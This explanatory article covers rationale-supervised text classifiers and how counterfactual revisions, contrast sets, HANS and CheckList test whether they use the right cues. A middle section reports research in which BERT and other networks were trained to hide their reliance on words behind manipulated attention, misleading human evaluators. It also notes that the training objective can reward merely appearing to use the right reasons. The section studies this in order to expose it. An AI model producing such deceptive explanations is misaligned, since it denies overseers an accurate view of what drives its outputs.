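# Testing rationale-supervised text models with counterfactual edits, contrast sets and HANS

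## What is rationale supervision, and what are the right reasons?

Rationale supervision trains a text classifier on both the correct label for each text and the words that a person marked as the reason for that label. The marked words are called the rationale, or highlight. The method, which many papers call explanation regularisation, adds a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's importance score for each word towards the human marks. Its proponents hope that the classifier will reach right answers for the right reasons, and will keep doing so when the text changes in ways the training data did not cover. Researchers have tested this with edited and specially constructed examples, mostly on models from the generation of BERT, a pretrained text encoder that Google released in 2018.

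Wang and Culotta (2020) point out in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that the name "Spielberg" tends to appear in positive film reviews, although the name itself expresses no praise. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "Spielberg made a great film" as positive. It may have used the director's name to do so, in which case it would also label "Spielberg made a dull film" as positive. The name is then a spurious cue, meaning a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier's reliance on a word is how much changing that word would change its prediction. This classifier would rely heavily on "Spielberg" and little on "great". Its accuracy on ordinary reviews would hardly reveal this, because the name and the praise tend to appear together.

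The coefficients of a simple linear classifier show such reliance. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) gives an example from data in which "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The classifier had a coefficient of 0.231 for "good" and −0.236 for "movie", so it labelled "Really good movie" negative. The coefficient for "movie" would also push it towards the correct label for "Terrible movie".

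It is not always obvious which cues are spurious. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) counts numeric ratings in IMDb film reviews as a spurious correlation, yet many people would call "9 out of 10" a good reason to label a review positive. It is a bad reason only if the task is to judge the prose. Deciding which reasons are right therefore requires deciding what the task is for. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) make that decision part of their definition in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They consider a model right for the right reasons if the implicit rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what domain experts know.

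An attribution assigns each input token a score that estimates how much the token influenced the prediction. Software usually displays these scores as a heatmap over the text. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) distinguish two properties of such a heatmap. It is plausible if it matches what people would mark, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. For the Spielberg review, a heatmap that highlights "great" is plausible and one that highlights "Spielberg" is not. But if the classifier used the name, only the heatmap that highlights "Spielberg" is faithful.

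### How people mark rationales

The other common task in this literature is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, use the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The label is contradiction because a dog cannot swim and sleep at once, and the words that express this reason are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

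Much of the training data comes from the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. According to *NILE* (2020), the premises came from image captions, and crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers writing this way fall into habits that link certain words to labels. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradicting hypotheses, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailed ones. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, compared with about a third for guessing.

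In the dog example, "sleeping" is both part of the rationale and a giveaway word. A model could therefore match the annotator by giving it a high score without comparing it with "swims".

Camburu and colleagues added human reasons to SNLI and called the result e-SNLI. Their workers saw the two sentences and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential and then composed a written explanation, a free-text sentence that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. The rules for highlighting differed by label:

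| Label | Where the worker had to highlight |
|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | at least one word in each sentence |
| Neutral | words in the hypothesis only |

The rule for neutral pairs served to keep workers from confusing the two sentences, but it also means that for about a third of the dataset, the highlights lie entirely in the hypothesis, the same text that a hypothesis-only shortcut uses. The written explanations also contain mistakes. Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 and put the error rate at 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several required points.

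Training requires a mark for each token, which Stacey and colleagues derive from either highlights or written explanations. With highlights, a token gets a 1 if the worker highlighted its word and a 0 otherwise. With written explanations, it gets a 1 if its word also appears in the explanation and isn't a stop-word such as "the".

For sentiment, the practice goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They asked annotators to highlight words and phrases that gave someone a reason to see the film, or not to see it, and told them they didn't need to mark everything. Marking rationales roughly doubled the annotation time for most people. Annotators also differed in how much they marked. Of two paid students, one marked 5 rationales per review on average and the other 10. Of the first student's rationales,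 70% overlapped with the second's, but only 42% of the second's overlapped with the first's. The lack of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a word is irrelevant, though many later training losses treat unmarked words as irrelevant.

Rationales take less work to produce if people don't have to annotate each sentence individually. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained some sentiment models on rationales marked sentence by sentence, and others on marks that a program made by checking each token against a general list of sentiment words.

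### The training objective

The objective has two parts:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss is the usual classification loss, the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct label. The explanation loss measures how far the model's attribution is from the human rationale. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Rationales are used only during training, so the model gets just the text at test time.

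The explanation loss requires an attribution method, a target for the method's output, and a measure of the distance between the two. The method whose output the loss trains is called the guided attribution, to distinguish it from methods that researchers use to inspect the model after training.

Rationale supervision can be applied to a model's attention weights. A transformer such as BERT updates each token's vector by taking a weighted average over the tokens of the text, and the attention weights are the weights in that average, which sum to one. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Stacey and colleagues supervised only the last layer's attention weights from the special classification token, whose final vector BERT uses to predict the label. For BERT, they supervised only three of that layer's heads.

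Input times gradient takes the derivative of the label's score with respect to a token's input vector and multiplies it by that vector. The result approximates how much the score would change if the vector shrank to zero. This requires one extra backward pass through the network. A third option is a learned extractor, which researchers train to output importance scores. Joshi and colleagues used one called UNIREX. To save computation, they trained it to match the human marks and support the task, but not to be faithful.

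The target starts as a list of zeros and ones, and Joshi and colleagues describe using it in that form. Stacey and colleagues divide each entry by the number of ones, so that the target sums to one as attention weights do. Without this step, the explanation loss could not reach zero on a sentence with two highlighted words, because two weights that sum to at most one cannot both equal one.

Take "Spielberg made a great film" and suppose an annotator highlights "great film". The attention weights before and after training are invented.

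| Token | Human mark | Target | Attention before | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| made | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| great | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| film | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The squared error adds up the squared differences between attention and target. Before training that is 0.50² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.52. The absolute error adds up the same differences without squaring them: 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.4. (Joshi and colleagues divide both sums by the number of tokens, here five.)

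The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplies each target value by the logarithm of target over attention and sums the results. Tokens with a target of zero drop out, which leaves 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.46 + 0.80 = 1.26. The unmarked tokens still matter indirectly, because any attention they receive leaves less for the marked ones.

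The order loss is more lenient because it only requires every marked token to score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked one, here "Spielberg" with 0.5. A marked token that falls short adds the square of its relative shortfall to the loss, which is (0.2/0.5 − 1)² = 0.36 for "great" and (0.1/0.5 − 1)² = 0.64 for "film", for a total of 1.00. Joshi and colleagues consider this loss useful when the human marks are noisy.

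| Distance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.52 | 0.035 |
| Absolute error | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| Order loss | 1.00 | 0 |

Suppose that the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.9 both before and after. The task loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 each time. With squared error and λ = 1, the value Stacey and colleagues chose for BERT, the total loss falls from 0.625 to 0.140. All of the improvement comes from the attention weights, and we can't tell from this calculation what the classifier would do with a dull film by Spielberg.

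### From annotator rationales to "right for the right reasons"

The first version of rationale supervision did not use attribution. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. From each review they made several contrast examples by deleting one highlighted passage at a time. They required the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the review with the passage missing. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. This method directly constrains how the prediction responds to a changed text, which is reliance in the sense above. Later methods that train an attribution do not constrain reliance directly.

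In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) came closer to the modern two-part objective. They chose the classifier's parameters to make both the labels and the annotators' highlights probable, using a statistical model of how a person would highlight a text if they weighed words as the classifier does. The logarithm of that joint probability is the sum of a label term and a rationale term, so training could fit the labels slightly less well in order to fit the highlights better.

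Ross and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks in 2017 and gave it the slogan "right for the right reasons". They penalised the gradient of the model's output with respect to input features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. They did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because those should be small when an example is far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

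Their clearest result comes from images. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in a corner, whose shade encoded the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 55% on the test set. With a penalty on the gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. This is good evidence because it relies on accuracy on test images where the cue no longer worked, and not on the size of the gradients.

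This case was easier than text, however, because the experimenters had planted the cue themselves and could mask exactly those pixels. Annotators of film reviews mark only the reasons, so any misleading cues remain unidentified in the unmarked text. Choosing λ is also harder than it seems. Stacey and colleagues chose the value that performed best on validation data, but Ross and colleagues warn that validation data may be a poor guide if it contains the same misleading cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equally large.

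Ross and colleagues also write that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, constraining them to match what experts know should bring the behaviour into line with that knowledge. The method therefore depends on the explanations being faithful.

### Why a low explanation loss proves little

Training lowers the explanation loss by adjusting the attribution scores that the loss measures, so the guided attribution will look more like the human rationale after training. The model may or may not also rely more on the words in that rationale.

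A model can attend to the words an annotator chose and still base its prediction on other words. By the last layer of a transformer, the vector at the position of "film" also contains information from the surrounding words, mixed in by earlier layers. If those layers copy the presence of "Spielberg" into that vector, the last layer can put its attention weight on "great" and "film", as the annotator did, and the prediction can still depend on the director's name.

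Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, reversed the usual aim and showed that networks can learn to withdraw attention from words they need. They added the penalty −λ log(1 − *a*) to the task loss, where *a* is the share of attention on those words. The penalty is zero when *a* is 0 and grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

In one experiment, they appended a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and trained BERT not to attend to the review, the only part that carries the sentiment. BERT's highest attention on the review across its heads fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, but its accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. With the review deleted, accuracy was 50.4%, about what guessing would achieve, so the model was still using the review despite giving it almost no attention.

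The researchers traced how the information got through in simpler networks, using the task of telling from pronouns whether a biography describes a woman or a man. A recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, had passed the information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly when the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. A network without connections between words could not pass the information along, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small attention weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

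Pruthi and colleagues found that manipulated attention weights misled three graduate students. The students saw predictions from models that used gender to tell surgeons from other physicians. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when shown the original weights, and none when shown the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale.

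These results carry over only partly to rationale supervision. Pruthi and colleagues set out to make attention misleading, and they forced it away from useful words. Human rationales mostly consist of useful words, so a network under rationale supervision can lower its loss by actually using them. The workaround also did not always succeed. On the film reviews, the accuracy of their recurrent network fell from 76.9% to about 61% when attention was forced away from the useful words. The experiments therefore show that rationale supervision could produce deceptive explanations, not that it does. The explanation loss would not reveal the deception, because the objective rewards a network equally for using the rationale words and for only appearing to use them.

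The other guided attributions also have gaps. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input. Ross and colleagues concede that it can be zero far from the decision boundary, so a confident model may show almost no gradient on "Spielberg" and still change its answer when someone replaces the name. An extractor trained only to match human marks may have even less to do with what the classifier uses.

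Some researchers avoid training the attribution for this reason. Resck and colleagues, who did not want to "teach the model how to tweak the explainer", trained the classifier to score the correct label higher when given the rationale alone than when given random words from the same text. For a small BERT-type model on hate speech, agreement between attributions and human marks rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Resck and colleagues concede that even this reasoning assumes an attribution method that truly reflects the model.

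Whether a model relies on part of a text depends on what it would predict if that part were different, so the direct test is to change the text. Changing "great" to "dull" should flip the prediction, but changing "Spielberg" to another director's name should not. Only the predictions are scored, so a model cannot pass merely by rearranging its attention weights. The claim that rationale supervision gives models the right reasons therefore needs tests that edit the input, such as contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to test examples. It also needs constructed tests such as HANS, in which familiar shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

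## What do counterfactual revisions, contrast sets and HANS test?

People create counterfactual revisions and contrast sets by editing existing examples until a different label becomes correct. HANS consists of new sentence pairs that a program generates from templates.

| | Counterfactual revisions | Contrast sets | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the examples | crowdworkers | experts, usually the dataset's authors | a program |
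| What changes | whatever the new label requires | a detail that matters for the task | word order and sentence structure |
| What stays fixed | the rest of the text | the rest of the text | all words of the hypothesis appear in the premise |
| How researchers score it | accuracy on originals and on revisions | accuracy and contrast consistency | accuracy for each correct label |

### Counterfactual revisions

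In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to edit texts. Each worker received a text and a new target label, and had to revise the text to fit that label, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. If a review mentions Spielberg, an editor following these instructions will usually leave the name in. The name then appears in both a positive and a negative review, and a classifier that relies on it gets one of them wrong.

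*SALAD* (2025) gives an example of a human revision. The original review is "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits roll." The editor changed "boring" to "fascinating", "blasphemous" to "soulful" and "glad" to "sad", and left the rest unchanged.

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb film reviews and sampled 2,500 of the others, half of them positive. Two editors revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and chose one at random for each review. The resulting test set has 488 reviews with one revision each.

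There are usually many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. When two editors revised the same review, on average only 25.5% of the positions changed by either editor were changed by both. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. Editors also changed star ratings, for example from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. A classifier that relies on ratings would get such a revision right, so the test cannot expose that reliance if one considers ratings a spurious cue.

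The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained only on original reviews. The Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Originals | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1,707 | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 1,707 | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| BERT | 1,707 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Support vector machine | 19,000 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
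| BERT | 19,000 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The support vector machine did no better than guessing on the revisions when it had the smaller training set. BERT lost only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this may be because its pretraining included text in which the same cues did not predict sentiment. Rationale supervision therefore has little room to improve a BERT sentiment model, at least as measured by these revisions.

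Part of the drop may come from the way crowdworkers write. A support vector machine trained only on revised reviews reached 91.2% accuracy on revisions and 58.3% on originals, so accuracy drops whichever set is used for training. BERT trained to distinguish revised reviews from originals reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

For inference, Kaushik and colleagues started from SNLI pairs and collected two kinds of revision. In the revised-hypothesis set, editors rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise fixed. In the revised-premise set, they did the reverse. Editors wrote a version for each of the two labels the original pair did not have. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. An editor changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which makes the pair neutral. Three other workers checked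 each label. The test data has 800 pairs of each kind.

BERT's accuracy fell much more on natural language inference than on film reviews. After training on about 500,000 SNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with revised hypotheses and 54.3% on pairs with revised premises.

The revised premises are harder because a model can't rely on the hypothesis alone to label them. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM that never saw the premise. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised premises, far below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. Because the hypothesis doesn't change, the network gives the same answer to the original and both of its revisions, which have three different labels. An answer that is right for the original is therefore wrong for both revisions, while one that is wrong for the original is right for exactly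 one of them. This gives an expected accuracy of (100% − 69%) / 2 = 15.5% on the revised premises.

On revised hypotheses, the same network scored 53.2%. The new hypotheses must therefore still contain words that reveal the label, so a model can do fairly well on them without comparing the two sentences. The revised premises are the better test of whether rationale supervision helps a model use the premise.

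### Contrast sets

A model's accuracy on originals and its accuracy on revisions do not determine how often it gets both members of a pair right. BERT scored 87.4% on originals and 82.2% on revisions, so it could have gotten both right in anywhere from 69.6% to 82.2% of pairs.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a score for this. They recommended that dataset builders also make small edits to some test examples, usually edits that change the correct label. The edits should test the abilities the dataset was meant to test, without introducing new difficulties. The editors don't consult a model, so that they don't tailor the edits to its weaknesses.

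To explain this, Gardner and colleagues picture every possible text as a point in space, with a boundary between texts whose correct label is positive and those whose correct label is negative. If a dataset covers only some regions, a model can classify every test example correctly with a boundary that is much too simple. Filling all the gaps is impossible, so they instead sample points close to individual test examples.

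The contrast sets paper defines the local decision boundary around an example *x* as the set of all pairs (*x′*, *y′*) for which d(*x*, *x′*) < ε. Here *x′* is another text, *y′* is its correct label, d measures the distance between texts and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically with labels that differ from the original's. There is no agreed way to measure distance between texts, so the experts judge whether an edited text is close enough.

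Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model labels the original and every edit correctly. Suppose each review has one edit that reverses its label. A model that labels every review positive gets 50% accuracy and 0% contrast consistency. Random guessing also gets 50% accuracy, but 25% contrast consistency.

For IMDb, three annotators spent about 70 hours re-editing the same reviews that the crowdworkers had revised. In one negative review, the writer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". An annotator changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", but kept the writer's mentions of high hopes, a bad review in the paper and the decision to sit through the whole film.

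Across the ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues used models at or near the best available in 2020. Five of the results, in percent, are:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
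| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | questions that require arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

(The first two DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.)

The IMDb figures show that when BERT failed on a pair, it almost always gave the original review and its reversal the same label. It got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits wrong, which adds up to 22.0%. It was inconsistent on 22.2% of the pairs, meaning that it got at least one of the two reviews wrong. If it had often got both wrong, the sum would be clearly larger than the share of inconsistent pairs. One would expect BERT to repeat the label if words that the editor left in place had determined the prediction.

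The experts' edits also seem to have been harder than the crowdworkers'. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, trained on 19,000 reviews, had nearly the same accuracy on the original reviews (93.2%) but scored 88.3% on the crowdworkers' revisions, about four points higher than the accuracy on the experts' edits.

A model might fail on edited texts because they are confusing, so Gardner and colleagues tested members of their own team on examples that others had edited. On IMDb, these team members scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, they scored 95.2% on the originals and 88.4% on the edits.

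Consistency figures from different datasets are not directly comparable, partly because a model has more chances to fail on a larger contrast set. IMDb has one edit per original, while BoolQ has nearly five. Comparing two models on the same contrast sets avoids this problem, but even a perfect score only shows that a model handles the edits someone thought of.

### Contrast sets from a grammar

None of the ten datasets tests inference. In *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020) automatically generated contrast sets for SNLI and for MNLI, a similar dataset with sentences from several genres. Their program parses a sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, alters the parse and generates the sentences the grammar allows for the altered parse. A language model, GPT-2, then picks the most natural one.

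Some edits change the label. "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not, so the label becomes neutral. Other edits, such as making both sentences passive, do not change the label. Li and colleagues therefore use "contrast set" more loosely than Gardner and colleagues do. The table shows the percentage accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type model with more extensive pretraining, after ordinary training on MNLI.

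| Edit | Correct label | Before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may" added to the premise | becomes neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 |
| premise in the future, hypothesis in the past | becomes neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| premise in the past, hypothesis in the future | becomes neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 |
| both sentences passive | unchanged | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| both sentences in the form "It is Alice who ..." | unchanged | 91.9 | 85.2 |

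Wrong labels partly explain the low scores. A program inferred the labels from rules, such as that statements about events at different times neither entail nor contradict each other. Li and colleagues give a counterexample: "Alice died" does contradict "Alice will be eating". Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels where the edit should preserve the label, but only 76% where the edit should change it. However, wrong labels on about a quarter of the pairs cannot explain an accuracy of 5% or 15%.

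Disagreements between the labels and the experts' readings matter more for high scores. When Li and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data, RoBERTa-large reached about 99% on all three label-changing edits. A reader who understood the sentences as the experts did would have scored about 76%. The model had probably learned to treat "may" or a mismatch of tenses as a sign of "neutral", a possibility Li and colleagues acknowledge.

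LIT could edit only about a fifth of the pairs, because both sentences had to pass through the grammar. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, it defines a model as consistent if the model gives the original and the edited pair the same label, even if that label is wrong. On the "It is Alice who ..." edits, RoBERTa-large had 91.0% consistency although it got only 85.2% of the edited pairs right, which would be impossible under their definition.

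### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) first named three shortcuts that an inference model might use, then generated sentence pairs on which those shortcuts fail. They called this dataset HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Wrongly inferred hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
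| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested, with lexical overlap as the most general, because every constituent (a complete phrase) is also a subsequence (an unbroken run of words), and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues separated them in the test by making sure that no lexical-overlap example was also a subsequence or constituent example.

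Training on MNLI favors these heuristics. Its training set contains 2,158 pairs in which lexical overlap gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could get these 133 pairs right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

There are ten subcases for each heuristic. In five of them the heuristic gives the right answer, and in the other five it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples per subcase, HANS has 30,000 pairs. The sentences use a small vocabulary in which nearly any noun can plausibly act on any other, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis merely because it sounds absurd. These are the ten lexical-overlap subcases, with the accuracy of a BERT trained on MNLI:

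| Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | yes | 100% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | no | 0% |
| Conjunction | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. | The secretaries saw the actors. | yes | 77% |
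| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | no | 39% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourists by the actor called the authors. | The tourists called the authors. | yes | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | no | 25% |
| Relative clause | The actors that danced encouraged the author. | The actors encouraged the author. | yes | 99% |
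| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | no | 18% |
| Untangled relative clause | The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. | The judges saw the athlete. | yes | 98% |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% |

The subsequence subcases use similar structures. For example, "The managers near the scientist shouted" does not entail "The scientist shouted", and BERT got 6% of such pairs right. The constituent subcases depend on the meaning of single words. BERT correctly recognised that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true in 50% of pairs, but its accuracy was only 1% on pairs with "or" and 8% on pairs with "probably".

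#### Why the total score is misleading

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Models trained on MNLI choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction, so McCoy and colleagues count the last two as non-entailment. They merged these labels because it was often unclear which of the two applied. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally take it to imply that the actor did not, which suggests contradiction.

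Researchers can merge the labels by taking the model's top label or by adding up its probabilities. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each, its top label is entailment, but the probability of non-entailment is 0.6. McCoy and colleagues used the top label and found that the choice made little difference, because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) merges the predicted labels of Llama-2-7B, a larger language model, in the same way.

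Half of the pairs are entailed. If *E* is the accuracy on that half and *N* the accuracy on the other, then

overall accuracy = (*E* + *N*) / 2.

A model that always answers "entailment" has *E* = 100% and *N* = 0%, so it scores 50% overall. A model that uses the three heuristics would also always answer "entailment", since every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Therefore, only the non-entailed half can distinguish a model that uses the heuristics from one that understands the sentences.

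The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested had overall accuracies between 50% and 55%. The results for each half, in percent, are more revealing:

| Model | *E*: overlap | *E*: subsequence | *E*: constituent | *N*: overlap | *N*: subsequence | *N*: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM, a recurrent network | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
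| SPINN, which uses parse trees | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI itself, but averaged only 12% on the non-entailed half of HANS.

A rise in *N* is not enough either, because a model can achieve it by answering "non-entailment" more often. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS. When the researchers added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models predicted non-entailment for about 87%. A model that answers "entailment" only 13% of the time can get at most about 26% of the entailed half right. Any comparison on HANS should therefore report accuracy on both halves. It should also average over several seeds, since *N* can vary a great deal between training runs.

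People's errors followed a different pattern from the models'. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so the HANS sentences are harder. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists who did not know the dataset scored 97%.

BERT had the capacity to do well on HANS, despite its low scores. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data, and BERT then scored 100% in all six parts of HANS. But it did not always generalize to templates it had not seen. When the training data left out the entailed passives but apparently still included the non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. A high HANS score is therefore much less informative if the model has trained on similar sentences.

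### Label-preserving edits and functional tests

Contrast sets and counterfactual revisions rarely show whether a model would ignore a change to the director's name, because the editors don't change it. Label-preserving edits change such details to test whether the prediction stays the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that borrows from software engineering and has three kinds of test. Invariance tests use label-preserving edits. Directional tests make a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Minimum functionality tests use simple new examples with known labels, many generated from templates. One template combines a negation, a positive verb and a noun to make sentences such as "I didn't love the food".

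CheckList reports failure rates, so lower numbers are better. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which had 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on a standard sentiment test set.

| Test | Kind | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | invariance | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name | invariance | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | directional | 0.0% | 13.2% |
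| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | functionality | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | functionality | 55.4% | 54.8% |

The two models differ by about two points on the ordinary test set, but by nearly 78 points on sentences that end by negating a negative expectation. Some other failures result from how the model was trained and scored. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian" because it had been fine-tuned to choose between positive and negative, while Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral only if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds.

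Invariance tests don't need labelled data because they only compare two predictions. For the same reason, a classifier that labels every text positive passes all of them, but it would have 0% contrast consistency on edits that reverse the label. Testing whether a model makes predictions for the right reasons therefore requires both edits that preserve the label and edits that reverse it.

### Newer models

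HANS scores still differ between methods of training BERT-size models. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. In its tests, ordinary BERT-base scored 52.4% on HANS overall and only 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Training that discounted the shortcuts the method found raised these scores to 63.8% and 54.3%. The 54.3% is a mean over three seeds with a reported spread of 18.9 points, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

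*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses the human-written SNLI revisions from Kaushik and colleagues as out-of-distribution test data, and translates them into other languages with the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3.

Researchers have also begun to use language models to write such tests. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automatic edits because a program that can reliably change a text's correct label must usually be able to do the task already. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite SNLI hypotheses. It took 500 test examples of each label and rewrote each hypothesis once for each of the other two labels, which gave 3,000 edited pairs. People checked only 10% of them. The premises stayed fixed, so the wording of the new hypotheses may partly give the label away, as it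 did in the crowdworkers' revised hypotheses.

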